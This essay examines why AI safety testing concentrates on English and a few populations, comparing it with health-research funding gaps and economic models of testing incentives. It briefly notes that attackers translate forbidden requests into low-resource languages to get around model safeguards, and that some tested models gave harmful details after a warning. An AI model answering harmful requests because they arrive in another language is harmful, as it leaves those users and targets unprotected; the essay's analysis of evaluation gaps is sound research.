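# Why AI Safety Testing Concentrates on a Few Populations, and Which Failures It Misses

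## What safety testing covers and why health research is the comparison

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system produces harmful output or behaviour, or fails in a way that hurts people. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, the test is usually a list of prompts. Some ask for something harmful, such as advice on money laundering. Others are harmless questions on the same subject, which test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Evaluators count over-refusal as a failure because a model that refused everything would do no harm but would also be useless. A grader marks each answer against written criteria, and the marks add up to a score. A developer may use the score to decide whether to release the model, delay it or add a safeguard (training or filtering meant to stop harmful output), and a customer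 may use it to decide whether to buy.

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but most of this testing happens in English and a few others. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) traces the imbalance to scarce data, uneven access to computing power and the fact that most researchers in the field come from a few countries. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or few research tools. Bengali usually counts as low-resource, even though it has some 230 million native speakers.

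First-party evaluation is developers' testing of their own models. Third-party evaluation is testing by anyone else, including government institutes, university groups, non-profits such as METR, and commercial firms. NIST, the US standards agency, also addressed its January 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, to deployers, meaning organisations that use someone else's model. Nine countries and the European Union back the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It notes that these evaluators will often be short of resources. It advises them to weigh the statistical benefit of more test items against the cost and to begin with small trial runs, but does not say what to prioritise when they lack the resources to do everything.

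### Populations, burden and coverage

A population is a group of people who share a trait that may change how a system behaves for them, such as language, country, age, skin tone or disability. A deployment context is the setting in which they use the system, including who the users are, their language, the task and the institutions involved. The same model can behave very differently in different contexts. Anthropic tested its model Claude Fable 5.1 on long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Through the bare interface that other firms build products on, which has no system prompt (standing instructions that steer the model), it responded appropriately in 60 per cent of cases, give or take 14 points. In Anthropic's own app, which has a system prompt, the figure was 94 per cent. A charity that builds a helpline on the bare interface starts from the lower figure unless it writes comparable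 instructions.

Burden is the total harm a problem causes in a population, whether or not anyone can pay to reduce it. Health researchers measure it in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to death or disability:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

A condition's disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Ten years with a condition weighted 0.2, followed by death thirty years early, adds up to 2 + 30 = 32 DALYs. Because DALYs put blindness and malaria on one scale, researchers can compare the money spent on each with the harm it does. AI harms such as wrong medical advice, a leaked home address and a refusal to answer a question about contraception have no agreed common unit, so estimates of their burden have to rely on proxies such as the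 number of users.

Market size is the amount that users, or those who pay for them, are willing to spend. It can be small when burden is large, since a disease that mainly affects poor people may do enormous harm but bring a drug company almost no sales.

The coverage gap is the difference between a population's share of use or harm and its share of testing. Suppose Kiswahili speakers send 3 per cent of a model's messages and Kiswahili prompts make up 0.5 per cent of its safety tests. Measured by use, the gap is 2.5 percentage points. Measured by harm, it could be wider if Kiswahili speakers use the model rarely but for serious matters.

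Three claims about an AI system are separate, and none follows from the others: that nobody has tested it for a particular group, that it works worse for that group, and that it has dangerous failures nobody has found. Whether a group is untested depends on what evaluators have done, and Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, distinguish a shortage of tests in a language from a shortage of text in it. They cite a contest to build hate-speech detectors in four languages. The best score in Bodo, the lowest-resource language of the four, was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.81 for English. The two scores come from different datasets, and more consistent labelling may explain part of the Bodo result. They therefore don't show that Bodo speakers get the better filter, but they do make it unsafe to assume that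 Bodo speakers get a worse one.

To establish that a system works worse for a group, someone has to test it for that group. Mustafa and Wu also report that WildGuard, a tool that detects harmful text, scored 78.89 per cent on Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, and 2.32 per cent on Tamil, which people in Singapore use on the same platforms.

Evaluators can test a population heavily and still miss a failure if they test for the wrong thing. The useful unit here is the failure class, a group of failures that share a cause and that a test designed for that cause would find. In one of the studies Mustafa and Wu review, models that looked safe on formal Indonesian prompts gave unsafe answers far more often to prompts in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese or Sundanese. Adding more formal prompts would not have exposed the problem.

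### One test, from design to release

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with 699 prompts in up to ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safeguards.

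Testers can first leave out a population when they choose which languages to test. The institutes wanted a mix of better- and worse-resourced languages, and chose ones in which they had fluent speakers. Their list included Telugu and Kiswahili, which many tests leave out, but not Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Even a widely spoken language is left off such a list if none of its speakers work on the project.

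The prompts came from three existing collections, by the consortium MLCommons, Japan's National Institute of Informatics and the company Meta. The institutes translated them from English into the other nine languages, with machine help and checks by native speakers. The Telugu test therefore includes a question about whether a man in Yokohama is the biological parent of someone called Mika. The Canadian team translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts were no longer requests for anything illicit.

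Translating test prompts can also make a model look safer than it is. Peppin and colleagues point out that a translated prompt can lose its harmful intent or turn into nonsense. If the model then gives a harmless answer, that answer counts as a success. Translated tests can leave material out as well. According to Mustafa and Wu, a team building a Chinese and English test found that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content. The team also dropped its whole category of sensitive topics because the right answers differed too much between the two languages.

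The alternative is a native-authored test, which speakers write in their own language from the start, but it costs more. Mustafa and Wu mention a hate-speech collection in 15 African languages that took more than 20 institutions to assemble. Even for a project that adapted existing prompts to 28 languages, the organisers paid professionals $19 to $54 an hour.

Someone then has to grade the answers. Vij and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether each answer was acceptable, and had people check its verdicts. The people and the automated grader disagreed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, and more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, where the grader had treated the warning as sufficient. For example, one prompt asked whether the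 writer could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model recommended legal advice but also explained that the hair needed its root, and the automated grader passed this answer while the human failed it.

In this exercise, the human verdict took precedence over the automated grader's, though most languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. Where an evaluator can't recruit any speakers of a language, only the automated grade is available, and nobody knows how often it is wrong. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking automated graders against people on a representative sample, but a mostly English sample mainly tests the grader's accuracy in English. Even when evaluators can recruit speakers, a handful of people end up representing a whole language. Peppin and colleagues give the example of French annotations that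 centre on France and overlook Québec and Senegal.

Averages can hide the results for a population even when it is included in testing. The mean share of acceptable answers was 85.1 per cent for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other. These means do not show that Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili each scored about 50 per cent on jailbreaking with at least one of the models, or that English scored below the best other language on privacy, by about 8 points with one model and 14 with the other. Languages with only some of the prompts translated could also be left out of the headline figures.

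Developers pool their results too. Anthropic reports a harmless rate of 99.30 per cent for Fable 5.1 on single risky requests about suicide and self-harm, across all tested languages. If one language supplied one prompt in fifty and every failure fell there, the model could fail on 35 per cent of the prompts in that language and still score 99.30 per cent overall. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the pooled figure could not reveal it. The International Network's guide recommends the mean for judging typical performance and worst-case statistics for judging risk. For a multilingual test, an obvious worst-case statistic would be the score of the worst language.

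The last step is the decision about release. The joint exercise didn't include one because both models were already public, but Anthropic's reports show how scores and reviewers' observations feed into such a decision. Before the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's reviewers noticed that the model sometimes treated self-harm as an effective coping strategy, and the company added wording to the system prompt to discourage this. There is no fixed pass mark, at least for scores of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a sister model, Claude Opus 5.5, records a harmless rate slightly below its predecessor's and worse results in conversations about tracking and surveillance. The company weighed these results against everything else it had measured and released the model. Populations without a score are left out of that weighing.

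### The comparison with health research

People who fund health research have faced a similar problem for much longer. No funder can afford to study every disease in every group. Some buyers are richer than others, so the most profitable research may not be the research that would prevent the most harm. Doctors routinely apply results from one group of patients to another, much as AI developers rely on transfer, the extent to which behaviour learned or tested in one language or setting holds in another.

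Viergever (2013), in *The mismatch between the health research and development (R&D) that is needed*, puts the for-profit share of health research funding at about 60 per cent and argues that companies will prefer profitable work. The result is best known as the "10/90 gap", the claim that under 10 per cent of spending went to the health problems of developing countries, which had over 90 per cent of the world's preventable mortality. Viergever also faults public and philanthropic funders, which provide more than 80 per cent of the money for neglected diseases but still leave high-burden diseases underfunded, partly because national agencies answer to national parliaments and nobody coordinates them. The government institutes that tested AI models in the languages their own staff spoke were in much the same position.

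Viergever judges the need for health research by the size of the health problem, whether new knowledge or products would help, and what research is already under way, so burden alone doesn't determine where research should go. Similarly, in AI, if a language has many users and serious failures but evaluators already know what is wrong, a repair may be needed more than another test.

The comparison is inexact in several ways, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion. Software costs almost nothing to copy, while a new medicine has to be manufactured and paid for patient by patient, and its price can keep it from the people it was meant for. Once a developer has repaired a model's behaviour in Telugu, every Telugu speaker who uses that model gets the repair at no extra cost. Test prompts are also cheap to share, although a public test loses value when its questions leak into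 training data. Because nearly all the expense comes at the start, the case for wider testing is stronger than the case for many drugs.

AI models change much faster than drugs. A drug remains the same molecule for decades, so an old trial can still guide a doctor. Anthropic launched *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) on 9 June and announced *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, with version 5.1 in between. A careful study by human graders in ten languages can easily take longer than a model stays current. Testers can reuse the prompts, but they have to pay for grading again with each version. This favours automated graders, even in the languages where they are least reliable.

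The largest difference from health research is that one AI model serves every market. When drug companies neglect a disease, patients go without a treatment, but speakers of a language that AI developers neglect generally still get the product, untested in their language. A closer medical parallel is giving children a medicine that researchers tested only on adults. Peppin and colleagues note that Mistral claims to support only a handful of languages, but that speakers of many others rely on its models.

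A shared model also gives developers a selfish reason to look at small languages, because an attacker anywhere can translate a forbidden request into one of them to get around the safeguards. But tests designed to stop attackers look for harmful answers to malicious prompts, so they can miss cases where a farmer or patient asks an ordinary question in the same language and gets a wrong answer or no answer.

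## Economic models of who gets tested

A simple economic account of who gets tested starts with a developer that looks only at its own costs. It builds a safety test for a population if

p × N × L > C

where p is the chance that its model has a failure nobody has found, N is the number of users the failure would affect, L is the developer's loss for each affected user, and C is the cost of the test. L covers cancelled subscriptions, compensation, fines and bad publicity, but not the harm that users bear themselves. Someone choosing tests on the users' behalf would replace L with the full harm per affected user.

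The following example is invented. Two markets are identical except in what a failure costs the developer.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 50 million |
| Chance of an unknown failure | 10% | 10% |
| Share of users it would hit | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of affected users | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm per affected user | $40 | $40 |
| **Expected harm to users** | **$2,000,000** | **$2,000,000** |
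| Developer's loss per affected user | $20 | $0.50 |
| **Expected loss to the developer** | **$1,000,000** | **$25,000** |
| Cost of the test | $200,000 | $200,000 |

In both markets the test would prevent ten times its cost in harm, but the developer builds it only in market A. It would build the test in market B only if its loss there rose to $4 per affected user, a tenth of the harm, or if the test cost less than $25,000.

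The example favors testing because it assumes that the test always finds the failure and that the repair is free. If the test caught only half of all failures, the expected savings would halve but both decisions would stay the same. A bigger problem is that the developer has to guess p, probably from complaints and earlier tests, so a population that nobody has tested, and whose complaints nobody reads, will seem to have few failures.

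Some large markets bring in little money. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) reports that India has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, but that OpenAI's managing director there described turning that use into paid subscriptions as a challenge. OpenAI launched a plan in India for under $5 a month and later gave new users a free year of it (杨, 2026, *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*). The same executive said that OpenAI's real focus was Hindi and the regional languages, because much of India doesn't mainly use English. A company that wants those future customers may put L well above what its users pay today. Comparing testing budgets by language with users and revenue by country would show how much of the pattern L explains. If budgets followed users and not revenue, L would explain little.

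Developers can also choose how much to spend, which softens the all-or-nothing result. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Each firm adds safety data until the next example costs more than the accidents it would prevent. Other things equal, a firm that relies on its own data ends up with an amount proportional to

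(b × M ÷ λ)^(1/(1+β))

where b reflects how much safety failures cost the firm, M is the size of the market, λ is the price of one more example, and β describes how quickly accidents fall as data accumulate. If β is 1, the exponent is one half, and a market with a hundredth as much money at stake gets a tenth of the data. The price of data matters as much as the size of the market, so if examples cost four times as much in Amharic as in French, a firm buys half as many. Tsoy compares firms and not languages, and the exact numbers depend on the curve he chose. Economists have measured how research responds to market size mainly for drugs.

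### Test results as a public good

A public good is available to everyone, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little AI safety because its benefits spread widely while each company pays its own costs. Each company or country can also spend less and still benefit from what others spend.

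Suppose a published test of medical advice in Hausa would cost $200,000 and save each of five developers $60,000. Together they would save $300,000, but none of them would gain by paying for the test alone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) gives a general formula for this problem. A private producer of tests keeps improving them until α times the social value of a further improvement equals the cost of that improvement, where α is the share of the value that the producer captures. In the Hausa example, α is 0.2. Whenever α is below 1, the producer stops too early.

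This explains why there is too little testing everywhere, but not why English gets most of it. To explain the concentration on English, α would have to be lower in some markets than in others, or the governments and foundations that make up the shortfall would have to favour their own languages. The second possibility fits the government institutes that tested the languages their staff spoke. It also implies that small languages with a committed public funder should have better tests than larger languages without one, which market size would not predict.

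If a developer keeps its test private, rivals can't use it for free, but each must pay to repeat the same work. Publishing a test also exposes its questions to leaks, so Esposito and Zhang would publish the methods and keep the live questions secret. Otherwise, a language whose testing depends on a single grant gets a test that is useful only for a limited time.

Esposito and Zhang also point out that when scores affect sales or regulation, companies have a reason to steer shared tests towards their own strengths. A developer whose model is poor in Amharic would rather leave it out, while a rival whose model is good at it would want it included. Competition could therefore widen coverage in some languages and narrow it in others.

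### Liability and regulation

Liability law can make L equal to the full harm. In the standard model, which Shavell (2005) sets out in *Liability for Accidents*, an injurer spends x on care, an accident happens with probability p(x), and it does harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × h

An injurer who has to pay h after every accident faces this sum, so they choose the best level of care. An injurer who expects to pay only part of h takes less care. In the invented example, the developer bears half the harm in market A and 1.25 per cent of it in market B.

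The argument that liability concentrates testing rests on the premise that the courts, regulators and journalists able to hold a developer accountable are mostly in rich countries. This is plausible but needs supporting figures, such as fines and settlements per affected user in each country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also observes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, a farmer who loses part of a crop after bad advice in Kiswahili may attribute the loss to the rain instead of the advice.

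Most accident law works through negligence, under which an injurer pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. Shavell notes that this standard can't include any part of care that the court can't observe. If a developer doesn't reveal which languages it tested, a claimant will struggle to show that it tested too few. Shavell also shows that an injurer that meets the standard tends to do too much of the risky activity, because it doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. For an AI developer, that activity includes offering the model in another country. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays whether or not it was careless, avoids both problems.

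Liability may also lead developers to leave a market. Under full liability in market B, the developer would expect to pay $2 million if it stayed without testing and $200,000 if it tested. It would test if it earned more than $200,000 there and withdraw if it earned less. Tsoy similarly finds that minimum safety requirements raise investment, but very strict ones can drive the supplier out of the market.

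New laws offer a way to check the argument. If a country starts to fine developers for harmful output, testing in its language should increase relative to testing in comparable languages elsewhere. Since languages cross borders, a rule in Spain might also lead developers to run tests that help people in Peru, at least for failures that don't depend on local law or custom.

Competition adds to the cost of testing, C. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Testing an extra language needn't delay the release if evaluators can do it in parallel with other tests, but if the release has to wait three weeks for a qualified reviewer, C includes three weeks of lost sales.

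### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Even without lawsuits, customers could punish an unsafe product by choosing another if they could tell the difference, but often they can't. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction and gets a fluent answer may never find out that it was wrong. Economists call such a product, whose quality is hard to judge even after use, a credence good.

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models two AI companies that each choose between a more and a less reliable system. The more reliable system is slower and costs more to develop and run. A company that chooses it can pay for truthful certification, such as an outside audit, but only some users understand what the certificate means. The others choose by price, speed and habit.

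Suppose, using invented numbers, that the reliable system spares each user $10 of errors, its slowness costs the user $1, and running it costs the company an extra $2 per user. Users who understand the certificate value the reliable system at $9 more than its rival, while the others value it at $1 less. If 20 per cent understand, users on average value it at 0.2 × $10 − $1 = $1 more than its rival. This is less than the extra $2 it costs to run, so the company earns less than it would with the less reliable system, even before paying for development or certification. It breaks even on running costs only when 30 per cent of users understand. Yet everyone who uses the reliable system gets the $9 benefit, whether or not they understand the certificate. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome a "quality trap", in which both companies offer the less reliable system although people would be better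 off overall if one of them switched.

The model has a single market, so using it to explain a coverage gap requires assuming that fewer buyers can interpret safety evidence in some places than in others. This seems likely where the only published scores are in English and a clinic in Kisumu has no staff to work out what they imply for Kiswahili. Buyers there may also take a good English score as proof that the product is safe in Kiswahili, in which case the developer gains nothing by testing Kiswahili.

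Zhang and colleagues stress that the usual remedies are not interchangeable. Certification works only if buyers can understand it, while liability raises the cost of unreliable systems even if they can't. A minimum standard removes the cheap option for everyone, including people who want it for casual drafting and can check the results themselves. By this reasoning, a Kiswahili safety label alone would do little in a market where few buyers could act on it.

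### Evidence from people like oneself

Doctors and patients have the same problem when they decide whether to trust a drug trial, and in their case researchers have run the experiment. Alsan, Durvasula and colleagues (2022), in *Representation and Extrapolation*, start from a model of how people read a trial that reports one average result and the share of participants who were Black. People think there is some chance, m, that race affects whether the drug works. A patient's estimate is then

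m × (estimate from participants of the same race) + (1 − m) × (estimate from all participants)

Few trials report results by race, so the model has people assume that the successes fell evenly across groups.

In an invented trial, a drug works for 80 of 100 participants. Before the trial, everyone thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of working, and is about as confident in that as if they had seen 20 earlier patients. They also think there is an even chance that race matters. If 5 participants are Black, a Black patient's estimate of the chance that the drug will work for them is 65.5 per cent after the trial. With 15 Black participants it rises to 68.9 per cent, and with 50 to 73.2 per cent. The first ten extra participants add 3.4 points, and the next 35 add only 4.3. Going from 5 to 15 Black participants lowers a white patient's estimate by a quarter of a point. Representation has diminishing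 returns, so giving more places to a group with almost none helps that group much more than it hurts a well-represented one.

Alsan and colleagues tested this on 137 primary care doctors in the United States. Each rated eight hypothetical diabetes drugs, all described as having been tested on 1,500 people. The researchers randomly varied how much each drug lowered blood sugar and the share of Black participants, from 0 to 35 per cent. When that share rose by one standard deviation, about ten percentage points, doctors' willingness to prescribe rose by 0.11 standard deviations, roughly half the effect of an equivalent rise in the drug's efficacy. The effect was close to zero among doctors who rarely saw Black patients and grew with the share of Black patients in the practice.

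The patient experiment included 275 people with high blood pressure, 139 of them Black and 136 white. They read about a real drug that researchers had tested at two sites. Some read about the site where under 1 per cent of participants were Black, and others about the site where 15 per cent were. The stated effect on blood pressure was the same. Among those who read about the less representative trial, 33 per cent of Black respondents expected the drug to work as well for them as it had in the trial, against almost 60 per cent of white respondents. The share of Black respondents who expected this was 20 percentage points higher among those who read about the more representative trial, which closed the gap. White respondents' answers didn't differ significantly between the two trials.

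These results come from survey answers, not actual prescriptions. Under 2 per cent of the doctors invited began the survey, although those who took part resembled other doctors in their areas in most respects. Black patients who saw the representative trial were not significantly more likely to want to ask their doctor about the drug. However, when the researchers contacted the doctors again weeks later, those who had responded more strongly to representation allocated more of a $5 donation to a campaign for minority recruitment, which suggests that their survey answers weren't just polite.

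The last part of the argument is that leaving a group out of past trials makes its members more expensive to recruit, because they expect less from new drugs and fewer agree to join the next trial. Three survey firms quoted Alsan and colleagues prices 4 to 130 per cent higher for Black respondents than for white ones. In an experiment with 272 people, Black patients who had read about a representative trial were 0.385 standard deviations more willing to join a similar one. A company that pays to build trust in a community therefore makes recruitment cheaper for its competitors too, so it has less reason to pay. Publicly funded HIV trial networks in the United States did invest in building trust.

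For AI, the effect on demand depends on disclosure. A hospital can respond to the make-up of a safety test only if the developer publishes something like the table of participants that medical journals usually print for a trial. Researchers could repeat the experiment by showing hospital buyers in Nairobi the same safety score and varying how many of the prompts were in Kiswahili. Testing the cost effect requires different evidence, such as records of what evaluators paid to recruit reviewers for their first and third tests in a language.

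The returns to AI testing diminish for statistical reasons, even if no buyer ever looks at the tests. If a model fails on 10 per cent of prompts, a random sample of 100 prompts measures that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Adding 100 prompts to an English test that already has 10,000 reduces its standard error only from 0.300 to 0.299 points.

### Fixed costs and existing data

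A test costs less where prompts, screened reviewers and a working grader already exist. Native speakers' wages are a small part of the cost. For *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak prompts in seven African languages, researchers hired two native speakers per language and paid $0.50 a prompt. At that rate, one pass through 1,000 prompts costs $500. For *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), another team paid 50 annotators $18 an hour to work in seven Southeast Asian languages, with 15 people for Thai and three for Filipino. All were students at a leading university who had passed an English test to get in, so the reviewers who are cheapest to find may write differently from most users.

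These wages are hard to reconcile with the formula at the start of this section. If a basic test costs a few thousand dollars, a developer should want one even in market B, where the developer would pay up to $25,000 for it. Either the rest of the work is expensive, or developers hold back for reasons other than money, such as a low estimate of p or having no one in the company who speaks the language.

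The rest of the work may well be expensive, because someone has to design realistic situations, screen reviewers, settle disagreements, repeat the grading for each new version and fix the problems the test finds. Esposito and Zhang argue that the hardest questions also need rare experts. In data from micro1, a company that supplies such experts, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. One vendor's data may not represent the wider market, but a midwife who speaks Hausa and knows how language models fail will be hard to find at any price. Developers' financial accounts, broken down by language, would show which of these costs is largest.

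AI can do some of the labour. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of more than 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Several AI models voted on each label, and people checked the process. Using AI this way will save the least labour in languages that the labelling models handle badly.

Fixed costs favour large groups in any market. Waldfogel (1999), in *Preference Externalities*, found that American cities with more Black residents had more radio stations aimed at Black listeners, but that a larger white population did not increase the number of these stations and may have reduced it. If safety testing follows the same pattern, a hundred million more English-speaking users will not lead to more tests in Telugu. A shared AI model is more like a newspaper that serves a whole city, and *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?* argues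 that groups with different tastes can hurt each other through the products a market offers. The same would happen in AI if a developer adjusted a model's refusals to suit its largest group of users and made the model worse for a smaller one.

### The case for concentration

Concentrated testing may still be the best use of the money. Suppose English tests find most of the failures in market B, and repairing them in English repairs them everywhere. If English testing removes 95 per cent of the failures, the chance that market B still has an unknown one drops from 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and expected harm to its users drops from $2 million to $100,000. A $200,000 test is then no longer worth building, even for someone who cares only about those users. With these numbers, a separate test pays for itself only if English testing removes less than 90 per cent of the risk.

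Concentration has a further advantage when results transfer. In Tsoy's model, safety work by the company that supplies the AI model helps every firm that uses it, so the work becomes more valuable as the number of firms grows. How much it helps depends on a transfer parameter, ρ, between 0 and 1. If the supplier collects n examples centrally, they are worth n^ρ examples collected for the task at hand. With ρ at 0.9, 10,000 central examples are worth about 4,000 local ones, but with ρ at 0.5 they are worth only 100. Both values of ρ are hypothetical, and Tsoy had business tasks in mind, but the difference shows that this argument for concentration depends heavily on ρ, which someone has to measure.

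Evidence from medicine gives the optimists some support. Alsan and colleagues cite a review of 290 drug approvals in the United States. About 80 per cent didn't report effects for Black patients separately. Of those that did, 98.1 per cent showed no difference in benefits and 91.4 per cent showed none in side effects. A separate review, which included studies done after approval, found racial differences for nearly 20 per cent of new drugs. Trials with few Black participants can easily miss a difference, so the first review probably overstates how well results transfer between groups. Even so, most drugs seem to work much the same across these groups, which counts against requiring a separate trial for every group.

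For AI, the direct test is to fix a failure using only English evidence and then check whether it persists in other languages. Controlled comparisons between languages partly do this, but they need to measure usefulness as well as refusals. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) warns that safety training can make a model less useful in some languages but not in English, a loss that ordinary safety scores won't show.

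The other strong argument for concentration is that everyone shares the gravest risks. Suppose a funder can spend its last $200,000 either on the test for market B or on checking whether the model helps people make a dangerous pathogen. If the pathogen test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing an outbreak that would do $100 billion of harm, it is worth $10 million, five times as much as the test for market B, and it would also protect people in market B. These numbers are invented too, and small changes in the probability would reverse the ranking. The argument also assumes that both tests compete for the same money, that another pathogen test would still find something after the earlier ones, and that the safeguards hold in every language an attacker might use. Records of what each additional round of testing found and cost would help to settle the second assumption.

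Funders also can't count on developers to test enough for shared catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If a company with $10 billion in assets causes $1 trillion of harm, it pays for at most 1 per cent of the harm, a smaller share than it would pay for some ordinary accidents. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to strong evidence of the effect in environmental accidents. The argument from shared risk can therefore guide whoever allocates a safety budget, but it is a poor defence of how the market allocates safety spending now.

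The third argument is that testing has a fixed cost. If market B's language had 2 million users instead of 50 million, the expected harm would be $80,000, and skipping a $200,000 test would be efficient. All these figures also depend on valuing harm at $40 in both markets. An economist who valued it by what people could pay to avoid it would get a lower figure for the poorer market, and might conclude that there was no problem there.

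Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, also argue that a market with high fixed costs will offer minorities less, and that this doesn't by itself show bias. They then looked for bias in American radio. They estimated what stations cost to run and how much each group listened, then calculated how heavily a planner would have to weigh each group's listening for the existing mix of stations to be best. White listeners had to count two to three times as much as Black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners 1.5 to 2 times as much as Hispanic ones. A similar estimate for AI would need the cost of a test in each language, the number of users and the harm each test prevents.

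## Statistical studies of where health research money goes

If research follows what buyers can pay, we would expect the diseases of poor people to get a smaller share of research than their share of the disease burden. Health researchers find a large imbalance of this kind, but its size depends heavily on what they count, and part of it may be justified.

### The 10/90 claim

The 10/90 gap goes back to the Commission on Health Research for Development, an independent international group that estimated in its 1990 report that the world spent $30 billion a year on health research. According to the summary in the Institute of Medicine's *Global Health in Transition* (1996), only $1.6 billion of this, about 5 per cent, went to the health problems of people in developing countries, which had 93 per cent of the world's years of potential life lost. The gap's name comes from rounding these two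 percentages. In 1998 an international foundation, the Global Forum for Health Research, began work to correct the gap (Eberlee (2001), in *Prioritizing International Health*, describes its launch).

The wording of the 10/90 gap changed as people repeated it. Lewis, in *Fighting the 10/90 Gap*, quotes a campaigner who contrasted the 10 per cent with the health problems of 90 per cent of the population. Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, quote a version in which 10 per cent of the money goes to diseases that cause 90 per cent of the world's health problems.

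The last version differs from the original claim. The Commission compared places, and its 93 per cent covered early deaths in developing countries from any cause, including heart disease and cancer. A heart drug developed in Boston may save lives in Lagos, but the Commission would hardly have counted the cost of developing it as money for developing countries' problems. Its measure also left out disability, which DALYs include.

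Critics have mostly attacked the version about diseases. Stevens (2004), in *Diseases of poverty and the 10/90 Gap*, written for a free-market think tank, called it factually incorrect because rich and poor countries increasingly suffer from the same illnesses. He put non-communicable diseases, such as cancer and heart disease, at over 60 per cent of the global burden. Companies spend heavily on these diseases, so the neglected ones can't make up 90 per cent of the burden. His figure may be too high, but *Poverty-related and neglected diseases* (von Philipsborn, Steinbeis and colleagues, 2015) gives a figure of half the burden in low- and middle-income countries in 2010, which is enough to support his point. The objection doesn't apply to the Commission's comparison of places, but that comparison doesn't show which diseases a funder should study.

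### Spending per DALY

In a narrower comparison, von Philipsborn and colleagues compared average yearly research spending from 2008 to 2012 on 26 diseases that mainly affect poorer countries with the burden of those diseases in 2010. The diseases caused 13.8 per cent of all DALYs and received 1.34 per cent of the money, $3.6 billion out of $266 billion a year.

| | Share of global burden | Share of research spending | Dollars per DALY |
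|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 3.32% | 0.24% | 8 |
| HIV/AIDS | 3.27% | 0.48% | 16 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.98% | 0.23% | 12 |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.82% | 0.07% | 4 |
| Rheumatic fever | 0.41% | under 0.01% | under 1 |
| Dengue | 0.03% | 0.08% | 266 |
| **All 26 diseases** | **13.8%** | **1.34%** | **10** |
| **All causes** | **100%** | **100%** | **107** |

Poverty alone can't explain the differences within this group. Dengue gets more than twice the average for all causes, while rheumatic fever, with over ten times dengue's burden, gets almost nothing. Leprosy gets $1,914 per DALY, but mainly because so few DALYs are left, and any disease that has nearly been eliminated will look overfunded on this measure.

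The true gap is probably smaller than the tenfold difference between $10 and $107. The spending figure for the 26 diseases comes from G-FINDER, a yearly survey that counts only money its participants report and can verify, while the world total includes estimates. G-FINDER also selects diseases partly because their commercial markets are too small to attract companies, so some of the shortfall results from how the diseases were chosen.

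Von Philipsborn and colleagues also make HIV look more neglected than it is, because they divide only part of HIV research spending by the HIV burden of the whole world. Moran, Guzman and colleagues (2009) explain in *Neglected Disease Research and Development* that the survey includes HIV drug research only if it is specific to developing countries, such as work on doses for children. Otherwise, spending on drugs for rich markets would swamp everything else. Malaria's figure of only $8 per DALY doesn't have this problem, because malaria does almost no harm in rich countries and has no large research budget there to leave out.

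The first G-FINDER survey found just over $2.5 billion of funding for 2007. Nearly 80 per cent went to HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Pneumonia and diarrhoeal illnesses received under 6 per cent, although Moran and colleagues describe their burden as equally high. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports a total of $4.17 billion for 2023, though part of the rise is due to inflation and the survey's wider coverage. The 2023 total was nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak, and PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* reports a further drop of nearly $97 million in 2024, the third yearly fall in a row. The money also comes from few sources. Impact Global Health notes that the Gates Foundation alone supplied 83 per cent of the philanthropic funding in 2023, so a change in one foundation's priorities could undo years of growth.

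### Whether research responds to burden

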